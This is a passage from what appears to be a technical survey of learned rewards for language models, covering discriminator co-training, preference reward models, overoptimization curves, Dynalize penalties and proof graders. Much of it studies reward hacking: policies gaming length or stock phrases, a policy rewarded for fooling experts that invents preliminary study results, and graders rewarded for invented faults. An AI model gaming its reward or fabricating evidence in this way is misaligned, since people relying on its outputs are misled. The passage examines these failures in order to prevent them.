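Countdown-Code gives 20 points to an answer that is readable but wrong. If every answer was readable, the policy solved about 85% of the problems with the larger discriminator (a score of 87.8) and about 65% with the smaller one (71.8).

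Models also learned faster with larger discriminators. On multiplication, training with the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter discriminators came close to the results of the exact reward after 2,000 steps and matched them by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, training with the 32-billion-parameter discriminator gave better results than the exact reward by 4,000 steps. With smaller discriminators, results levelled off or got worse, so more training didn't make up for a weak discriminator.

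On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the exact reward is within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer. These results support the claim that RAL can match exact rewards on those tasks with extra training, but not that it is better. On chemical formulas, RAL's lead exceeds the margin of error. Bou and colleagues suggest that the discriminator helps when every attempt in a group is wrong, because it can still rank them, and its scores did tend to fall as errors grew. But plain fine-tuning beat the best reinforcement learning method on that task by 12.9 points.

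### Abstracts that pass for real ones

Bou and colleagues then tested tasks without an exact check. In one, the prompt asked for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, but all 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. By the end of training, nearly all of the policy's abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as at the start.

For comparison, they trained another policy against a frozen model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave Haiku a prompt naming the field and a real abstract to compare with each generated one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, a repetition that a frozen judge has no way to penalize.

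In the largest experiment, a 32-billion-parameter policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title, and the discriminator had 235 billion parameters. Biomedical PhD holders and students then saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick out the generated one.

| Author of the generated abstract | Human evaluators fooled (%) |
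|---|---|
| Policy after RAL | 55 |
| Same policy before training | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 |

Guessing would give 50%, which falls within the 95% interval around RAL's figure (46% to 64%), so the evaluators could not reliably tell its abstracts from real ones. However, the policy already fooled more people than the commercial models did before training, so RAL added about 11 points. The effect on automated judges was clearer. The untrained policy fooled five language models at most 4% of the time, but after RAL training they mistook its abstracts for real ones in about 35% of comparisons.

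None of this measures whether the proposed science is good. One of the generated abstracts reports preliminary mouse studies in which a new kidney treatment outperformed an existing drug candidate. The policy was given only a title, so it invented the studies. Real grant abstracts often cite preliminary results, so rewarding the policy for resembling those abstracts encourages it to make up results. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the discriminator.

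### Can resemblance teach correctness?

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on D alone, which is almost the same as RAL's reward. The policies learned to make small, human-looking edits, but their bug-fixing accuracy didn't improve, and they made little progress on Countdown-Code. Bou and colleagues, however, report that the same kind of reward matched exact checks.

In theory, a learned discriminator should be able to replace an exact checker when every reference is correct. A wrong answer then never appears among the references, so an ideal discriminator scores it 0. Suppose a multiplication problem has one right answer, which the policy writes with probability p. The ideal discriminator scores that answer 1/(1 + p) and everything else 0. At p = 0.25, the right answer scores 0.8. After GRPO rescales the scores, the policy gets the same advantages as it would from an exact checker.

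The argument also covers bug fixing, provided the human patches work. A patch that fails its tests would score 0 because no human reference patch fails them. The two teams' results therefore don't conflict in principle. Damani and colleagues' discriminator fell far short of the ideal, and there are several possible reasons. Countdown-Code is the best place to look for them because both teams used it.

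| | VARL's discriminator-only run | RAL |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 3B, fine-tuned first | Qwen3, 1.7B |
| Discriminator | 3B | 1.7B to 32B |
| Training | One pass, about 117 steps of 128 problems | Over 4,000 steps of 64 problems, at least 17 passes |
| Longest output | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| References | o4-mini, 10% cheating | GPT-5.5, all checked by a program |
| Discriminator's input | Both files in full | The expression, a note of whether the test changed, and the rules in words |

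Capacity can't be the whole explanation. In one run, RAL's discriminator was no larger than its policy, and the policy still did far better than fine-tuning. RARO came close to exact rewards with a single model as both policy and discriminator. Training length is a strong candidate, because about 100 policy updates may be too few for a discriminator to move from surface differences to judging arithmetic. Bou and colleagues describe this progression as a curriculum. Once the policy matches the references' length and layout, those features no longer distinguish its outputs from the references, and the discriminator has to rely on deeper differences.

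RAL's discriminator also received hints about what makes an answer correct. Its Countdown-Code prompt states that a valid solution uses each number once and reaches the target, and its multiplication prompt describes the references as exact products. No program scored the policy's answers during training, but on Countdown-Code a program had removed the wrong references. The chemistry prompt contained no such hint, and RAL worked there too, so the hints aren't always necessary.

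Some tasks leave more room for style than others. A product or a formula can hardly vary in style, so correctness is nearly the only difference between a reference and a generated answer. A generated patch can differ from a human one in size, names and layout, all of which are easier to detect than a subtle bug. RAL has no result on a task like bug fixing, where free-form answers can be checked exactly.

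Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating Damani and colleagues' discriminator-only run on Countdown-Code for 120 and 4,000 steps, using discriminators of 3 and 32 billion parameters at each length and keeping the policy, references and prompts the same. If the small discriminator succeeds at 4,000 steps, the original training was too short. If only the large one succeeds, capacity was the limit. If all four runs fail, the next changes to test are clean references, the written rules and longer outputs. Each run should be accompanied by an exact-reward run of the same length.

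Repeating the four runs on bug fixing would then test whether the result extends to answers that have a style. Researchers should also measure how often the discriminator ranks a working patch above a broken one of the same size. A discriminator that has only learned to prefer small edits would do so about 50% of the time.

### Length, format and what the discriminator may see

Length is the easiest shortcut to find and the best measured. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a discriminator simple enough to inspect. It receives only eight numbers for each answer, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics and the length. GPT-5.1 wrote the reference answers to everyday prompts, for either adults or children.

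With a frozen discriminator, the policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the references averaged 532. Answers grew because the discriminator's weights favored longer ones for both audiences. By the end, a reference outscored a policy answer only about 8% of the time. Refitting the discriminator during training kept answers near 648 tokens, and references outscored policy answers 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected when the two are indistinguishable.

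The policies' win rates against the original model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, show what the shortcut cost and how to avoid it.

| Starting model | Length visible: frozen | Length visible: refitted | Length hidden: frozen | Length hidden: refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.0% | 72.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the references | 58.1% | 85.8% | 83.7% | 84.6% |

A frozen discriminator did almost as well as a refitted one once length was hidden. For the policy that started from the original model, hiding length helped more than refitting did. Hiding a shortcut requires knowing about it in advance, which is harder with a discriminator that reads whole texts and has no list of weights to inspect.

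Damani and colleagues had the same problem with stories. A discriminator given the full text relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. They then gave the discriminator only a summary of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, which made training steadier and raised the win rate during training. However, the policy gets no reward for anything the summary leaves out, such as sentence rhythm.

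Format is easier to handle because a program can check it. In RAL, an answer with missing or broken tags gets a reward of 0 and never reaches the discriminator. For abstracts, the program also strips line breaks and extra spaces from both the human text and the policy's text. Otherwise the discriminator could identify the policy's text by its layout and ignore the content.

Another approach changes the labels instead of the input. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses references that include full reasoning. It counts a policy's solution as a positive example if its final answer matches the reference's, and adds copies of the references with deliberate errors to the negatives. Both classes then contain solutions in the policy's style and in the references' style, so style alone no longer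 separates them. Matching answers works much like using an answer key, so the method suits only tasks whose final answers can be compared. It beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions of the reward for each combination.

Co-training can be unstable even with a good choice of input. In the grant experiment, the discriminator's accuracy repeatedly fell as the policy found a new way to fool it, then recovered. The rate at which the policy fooled outside judges also rose and fell. Damani and colleagues say their safeguards reduced the instability but didn't remove it. The final model's quality therefore depends partly on when training stops. On the three tasks with known answers, Bou and colleagues reported each run's best accuracy on the held-out problems. Developers who use RAL because they have no exact check can't choose a stopping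 point that way, and the discriminator's own score is a poor substitute.

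## Learning from human comparisons

People can often tell which of two answers they prefer, even when they couldn't write a good answer or score either one. A reward can therefore be learned from their choices without anyone writing a good answer, which learning from demonstrations requires. A reward model trained on these choices is called a preference reward model, and its score measures people's approval of an answer.

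### From choices to a reward

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) describes the standard procedure, which covers the first four steps below. The fifth step guards against reward hacking.

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, then have it write two answers to each prompt.
2. A person picks the better answer in each pair.
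3. A reward model learns from these choices through the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
5. At intervals, the developers test the policy against evidence that plays no part in the reward, such as new human comparisons or a benchmark with a different judge. They stop when those results stop improving, even if the reward is still rising.

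With r as the reward model's score and β as the weight of the penalty, step 4 maximizes

average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

A preference differs from an error label even when the raters are careful. Suppose someone asks how to adapt a cake recipe from a 20-centimetre round tin to a 30-centimetre one of the same depth. Answer A is friendly and well laid out, and says to multiply every ingredient by 1.5. Answer B is one blunt line that says to multiply by 2.25. B is right because area grows with the square of the width. But seven out of ten raters choose A, perhaps because 30 is 1.5 times 20 and they see nothing to check.

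An error label would be 0 for A and 1 for B, however many raters preferred A. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores log(7/3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B, which exactly reproduces the 70% share of raters who preferred A. More comparisons from similar raters would only make the estimate of that share more precise.

Training can then exaggerate the majority's view. If the starting model writes A half the time and B the other half, the policy that maximizes the objective favours A by odds of (7/3)^(1/β). With β = 1, it writes A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never writes B, the right answer.

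The score can therefore be misleading either because people's choices differ from what is correct or because the reward model mispredicts those choices. The best-known experiments on preference reward models measure only the mispredictions.

### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimizes against an imperfect reward model for too long. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models. Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined true quality as its score, which they called the gold score.

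The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each of these proxies, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With either method, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

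Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gold score's gain over the initial policy followed two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at d = 1. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, where its slope, 1 − 0.2d, is zero. The gain falls back to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

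These values of a and b are only for illustration. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2. They had chosen the best-of-n formula using data from at most 1,000 answers, so the results beyond 1,000 tested its predictions.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves toward answers unlike those in the comparisons.

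Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its start but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Ono and colleagues used the same gold-model design with newer models and also examined the policy updates. When they trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell toward 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. With accuracy that low, the reward model often gives a bad answer a positive advantage, so the update makes that answer more likely.

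Their remedy gives less weight to answers whose advantage could easily change sign. For each answer they calculate

margin = size of the advantage / distance of the answer's internal features from the group's average

and multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/margin, where ε is a tolerance for error in the reward model. With ε = 0.1, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 1 keeps 80% of its weight. At a distance of 10, the weight becomes −1 and the update reverses.

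On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, ordinary training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference answers from 37.8% to 26.9%, while reweighted training raised it to 48.6%. The method still needed a KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed under a very weak one with or without reweighting. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose every method's settings, so developers would need a comparable outside measure to do the same.

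### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues' formulas describe how far to push against a given reward model, but they found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add that missing variable. With M as the number of comparisons and K as the KL divergence the policy may spend, they prove that in a simplified model

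gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The amount of data limits the policy because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better on average than pick the best of that pool. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so a much larger pool helps very little. Doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √log M by less than 3%.

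The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. This gives developers only a rate of growth, not a specific budget, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

To test how the highest gold score reached by best-of-n depends on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded this peak for each proxy, using up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

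Plain log M explained 99.0%, not significantly worse than √log M. The larger proxies favoured √log M more clearly when the labels contained no noise. Under either formula, the returns from increasing M diminish steeply. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it doesn't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues have not tested human labels or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their result concerns the height of the peak, so it doesn't replace the 2022 formulas for the decline that follows.

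### A preference model in an open recipe

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an openly available base model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. Stages with exact or hard-to-exploit rewards came early, and preference training came last so that the policy would spend less time optimizing a reward it could easily exploit.

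Chang and colleagues took their prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and discarded examples with missing or degenerate answers, which left 75,815 prompts. They collected no new human choices and didn't use the dataset's own answers or preference labels for training. Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the policy's answers, and GRPO updated the policy.

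Answers had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming more useful, so the researchers added a length penalty. It lowers an overlong answer's score only if that score is positive. A cut-off at zero is questionable because a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero point. Preferred answers in HH-RLHF scored −4.2 on average, while those in another dataset scored 17.1. An overlong answer with a score of −4.2 would receive no penalty.

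The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29 but gave no rule for choosing it. During training, they tracked scores on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. Those scores came from the same Skywork model that supplied the reward, so they could show whether gains carried over to new prompts but not whether the policy was exploiting the reward model.

The final benchmark results are better evidence because a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. Preference training raised the win rate against an older GPT-4 model from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. On creative writing, the finished model trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 60.3%.

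The choice of prompts mattered a great deal. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. HelpSteer3, a more varied set of prompts, was hard for the reward model to score consistently, and the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met all the constraints. A preference model that works well for everyday requests can therefore do harm on prompts where the quality of an answer depends on details the preference model can't check.

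### Retraining the reward model on the policy's answers

Rufus-Air kept its reward model frozen. The alternative is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the policy. Like co-training a discriminator, this lets the reward model learn from answers it previously scored too highly.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a larger reward model that replaced human raters. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample.

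Old comparisons can contain information that new ones lack. If the policy now opens every answer with "Great question", a comparison between two of its answers gives no information about whether people like that opening, so a reward model retrained only on such pairs gets no training signal to penalize it. The starting point for each round of policy training also matters. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was reliable but discarded earlier progress, while continuing from later policies often failed to undo early overoptimization.

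Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining a reward model can reinforce its errors. The policy's answers determine what the reward model learns from next, but the usual policy update treats the reward model as fixed. The policy therefore moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, and these come to dominate the new training data. They call this feedback loop alignment collapse.

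They illustrated this with a small simulation in which the true quality of every action was known. The reward model was a small neural network trained on only the 50 most recent samples. The policy at first approached the best action, then drifted away from it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger model often improved the outcome considerably. This fits with Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping old data helps, though neither team used human raters.

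Gauthier and colleagues' remedy is to make the policy's update account for the next round of retraining. If U is an answer's true quality and s measures how strongly training on the answer would change its own score, a simplified version of the corrected reward is

r − γ s (r − U)

Suppose γs = 0.5. An answer with a score of 5 and a true quality of 2 gets 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. An answer with a score and true quality of 4 stays at 4 and now ranks higher. Developers don't know the true quality U, so a practical version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in the latest retraining. This assumes that an answer whose score has just dropped is probably still overrated.

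They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, with another language model supplying the preferences. A separate model compared answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard retraining in 63% of comparisons. The practical version won 242, lost 201 and tied 374, a 55% win rate excluding ties. This advantage is small, and so was the experiment, which doesn't show whether the standard run had collapsed. The analysis is more useful for identifying that retraining is risky when the reward model has little capacity and learns mostly from the current policy's answers.

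### Dynalize: penalties written during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and use penalties to correct its score during training. In their method, Dynalize, a language model reads some of the policy's answers and lists recurring faults that the reward model seems to score highly. The penalties are therefore based on what the policy does, unlike a rubric-based reward, whose criteria are set in advance.

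1. Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent answers, their scores and the current list of penalties.
2. It looks for flaws in the answers that scored above their group's average, since training reinforces those. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a flaw that appears in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A second check rejects the new penalty if an existing one already covers it.
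4. A smaller model, the judge, checks every training answer against the whole list.
5. When none of the sampled answers triggers a penalty any more, the system removes it.

training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the health company Sword Health, tested Dynalize on counselling conversations and short stories. The counselling reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model learned from readers' preferences. They trained the policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, for 200 steps on each task. The outside benchmarks used a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories.

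| Reward | Counselling: best checkpoint | Counselling: final | Stories: best checkpoint | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, reward-model scores kept rising while benchmark results fell. The share of counselling replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize reduced such patterns and ended with better benchmark results, despite lower reward-model scores.

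The final scores overstate the benefit for developers who use outside evidence to decide when to stop training. They would keep the best checkpoint from each run, which cuts Dynalize's lead from 0.43 to 0.23 in counselling and from 5.7 to 3.2 in stories. The Dynalize runs also declined slightly after their peaks.

Baldo and colleagues tried retraining the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found, but the policy still exploited it, mostly in new ways. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Each new pair matched a high-scoring answer that triggered no penalty with one that triggered at least one penalty. The new reward model was about as accurate on test data as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). They retrained only once, so their result doesn't rule out the gradual improvement that Wolf and colleagues saw over several rounds.

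Dynalize's main overhead is the judge, since a run of 200 steps with 512 answers each requires about 102,000 checks. GLM 5.2 runs only about 40 times and works in the background, so it doesn't delay training. The method also responds late, because a habit must already appear in several answers before GLM 5.2 can write a penalty for it. For example, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered that opening.

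The quality of the corrected reward depends on the models that write and apply the penalties. Despite the check for duplicates, five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. If all five were active, one long explanation could take 2.5 points off an answer's reward, while the average reward-model score late in training was about 1. Another penalty targets phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which GLM 5.2 treated as padding but a psychologist might consider good practice.

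GLM 5.2 also scored both benchmarks, so it could have favoured policies that avoided the flaws it had described. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rescore the counselling conversations, and both found a similar or larger advantage for Dynalize. They didn't repeat this check for the stories, so the evidence that Dynalize improves quality is stronger for counselling. In both cases the evidence comes only from language models' scores, because no human readers or psychologists compared the final policies.

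## Training a model to grade proofs

A proof consists almost entirely of the kind of detail that preference models can't reliably check. Checking the final answer isn't enough either. One competition problem concerns repunits, the numbers 1, 11, 111 and so on. It asks for every polynomial f with real coefficients that turns repunits into repunits. The answer is

f(x) = ( 10ʲ (9x + 1)ᵈ − 1 ) / 9, for integers d ≥ 0 and j ≥ 1 − d

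A repunit n with k digits satisfies 9n + 1 = 10ᵏ, so f(n) is the repunit with j + dk digits. This shows that the listed polynomials work, but the harder half of the proof is showing that no others do. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a model's solution that gives the right formula but dismisses the harder half in one sentence, on the grounds that repunits are "infinite and distinct". A check of only the final answer would accept this solution. Many other problems require only a proof, so they have no final answer to check.

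To use Lean, someone must write the proof in its formal language, which usually takes expert effort. AI systems can now do this for some major results. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since 1979. Both proofs came with Lean versions, which were 73,000 and 440,000 lines long, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). A person still has to check that the formal theorem and its definitions are the intended ones, because Lean only checks the reasoning.

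A proof grader is a learned verifier that scores proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. It needs no translation, but it gives no guarantee.

### Matching expert scores

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader that works without a reference solution, since open problems don't have one.

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for a proof.
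2. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and error-prone.
3. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or serious gap got 0.
4. The grader, which started as another DeepSeek model, read each problem and proof, described any faults and gave its own score.
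5. GRPO trained the grader to match the experts.

With F as 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't,

reward = F × ( 1 − |grader's score − expert's score| )

A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns half the reward. This favours the middle score when the grader is unsure. If a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 0 and a 30% chance each of deserving 0.5 and 1, answering 0 earns 0.55 on average and answering 0.5 earns 0.65, even though 0 is the most likely score.

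### Invented faults and the meta-verifier

This reward does not depend on the grader's reasons. The repunit solution deserves a 0 because half the proof is missing, but a grader would still earn full reward if it gave a 0 because it falsely claimed that the formula fails at n = 1. For every flawed proof, a grader can earn full reward by giving the right score for the wrong reasons. This matters because people and models may use the grader's list of faults to revise a proof.

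Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier. Experts scored the grader's analyses from 0 to 1, according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Reinforcement learning then trained a second model to predict these ratings, and the grader's reward became

reward = F × ( 1 − |grader's score − expert's score| ) × meta-verifier's rating

The false claim about n = 1 now gets no reward if the meta-verifier rates it 0. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier produced both ratings and was also part of the reward, so some of the gain could come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

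In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter grader on university-level proofs to test whether rewarding good reasons also improves the verdicts. Their meta-verifier had an easier task than DeepSeek's because it compared each analysis with an expert-written one. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The table adds one change at a time.

| Grader | Correct proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) |
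|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| More expert-labelled hard proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| About 1,200 extra correct proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Accepts only if eight passes all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 |

Rewarding the reasons increased the grader's rejection rate for flawed proofs by 4.8 points. The test contained only 94 proofs, so the gain is at most five proofs. The balance of the training data made a bigger difference. Most of the hard proofs that experts labelled were flawed, and a grader trained on them learned to reject proofs too often. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then kept the repairs that strong models judged correct.

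### Labels without an expert for every proof

Expert labels get more expensive as proof-writing models improve and make subtler errors. Shao and colleagues developed an automatic procedure for labelling new proofs.

1. The grader writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times. It confirms the analysis if a majority of the checks uphold the findings.
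3. If the meta-verifier confirms at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score, that score becomes the label.
4. If it confirms no fault in any analysis, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n = 8 and k = 2, and five analyses score the proof 1, one scores it 0.5 and two score it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both analyses that gave 0, the label is 0. If it confirms only one of them, the proof gets no automatic label. If it confirms none of the three analyses that gave scores below 1, the label is 1.

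Suppose instead that a proof has one fatal error, which each analysis finds 30% of the time, and that the meta-verifier is always right. If the analyses are independent, the proof gets its correct label of 0 about 74% of the time. About 20% of the time only one analysis finds the error, so the proof gets no label. The remaining 6% of the time, every analysis misses the error and the proof enters the training data labeled as perfect.

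More analyses would reduce that 6%, but only if their errors are independent. Kong and colleagues' results suggest that they often aren't. Their grader accepted 23% of flawed proofs on a single pass and 15% when eight passes had to agree. Eight independent passes would have accepted almost no flawed proofs, and only about 19% of correct ones. If the grader can't recognise an error, every analysis will miss it, and training on the automatic label will then reinforce that failure.

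Shao and colleagues used only automatic labels in their last two rounds of training. They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no agreement rate.

Different model graders can also make the same mistakes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One of its models had trained on 236,360 examples of grading and 52,016 of meta-verification. The system's own graders and a separate panel of models both estimated its total at about 32 points out of 42, while the official graders gave it 30. The small difference came entirely from the same two problems, on which both groups of models gave too much credit.

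Yang and colleagues (not the team that studied stop tokens) used agreement between models as a first filter and human checks as a second. They first released their method as Proof-RM in February 2026. They had four models produce proofs for olympiad and university competition problems. Some proofs were new attempts, some reworded a reference solution, and some filled in key steps missing from a reference solution.

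Three models then gave five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept only the proofs with unanimous verdicts. They grouped these by problem source, writing method and model. People checked a sample from each group in up to three rounds, as the required agreement rose from 75% to 90%, and the team dropped any group that failed a round. Of 30 groups, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The final dataset has 20,904 examples. The checking took less than 100 hours, while Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

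Requiring unanimity discards the proofs on which the models disagree, which may be the most useful for training a grader. Many labels can also be predicted from how the proof was written, so a grader could earn much of its reward by recognising the method. GPT-5-mini's rewordings of solutions from one source include 1,252 correct proofs and 75 flawed ones, while one group of filled-in proofs has 80 correct and 635 flawed.

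The grader's reward depends only on the verdict, which caused two problems in training. The first was unstable response length. Early in training, the grader accepted most proofs after a short analysis. Standard GRPO gives every response the same total weight, so each token in a short response counts for more, and the grader drifted toward brief acceptances. When every token had equal weight instead, the analyses became long and repetitive. A 60/40 mixture of the two schemes kept the length stable.

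The second problem was that garbled analyses earned full reward whenever they ended in the right verdict. Once such analyses appeared, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps. Yang and colleagues added another model that looks for repetition and broken text and cancels the reward when it finds any. This model flagged at most 2% of outputs in one stretch of training. It doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent analysis with an invented fault still earns full reward if its verdict is right.

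Before training, graders with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were all about 72% accurate on 238 human-labelled proofs. Training raised this to 76.8%, 79.0% and 82.4%. GPT-5-mini, one of the models that supplied the training labels, scored 74.6%. Yang and colleagues' breakdown by type of error implies that the 8-billion-parameter grader still accepted about 43% of flawed proofs after training, down from 56% before. Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness, which would matter if the grader's verdict were used as a reward.

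Lean can also provide labels by checking training proofs, even if the finished grader reads only prose. In Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues' *LeanPRM* (2026), a language model writes each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without feedback on whether the Lean code works. Steps before the first failure count as correct and the rest as incorrect. A second model tries to remove failures caused only by Lean's syntax. This produced 152,005 labelled steps from 10,634 proofs with no human labelling.

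An exact checker doesn't guarantee exact labels for the English text. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-examine steps labelled as errors, it judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound in each of the two most common classes of error that they kept. Training on these labels still raised a 4-billion-parameter grader's balanced accuracy on IMO-GradingBench, a set of expert-graded olympiad proofs, from 53.8% to 66.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The same model trained on human step labels from an older dataset reached 57.0%, though it did better on ProcessBench.

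### Does training teach a grader mathematics?

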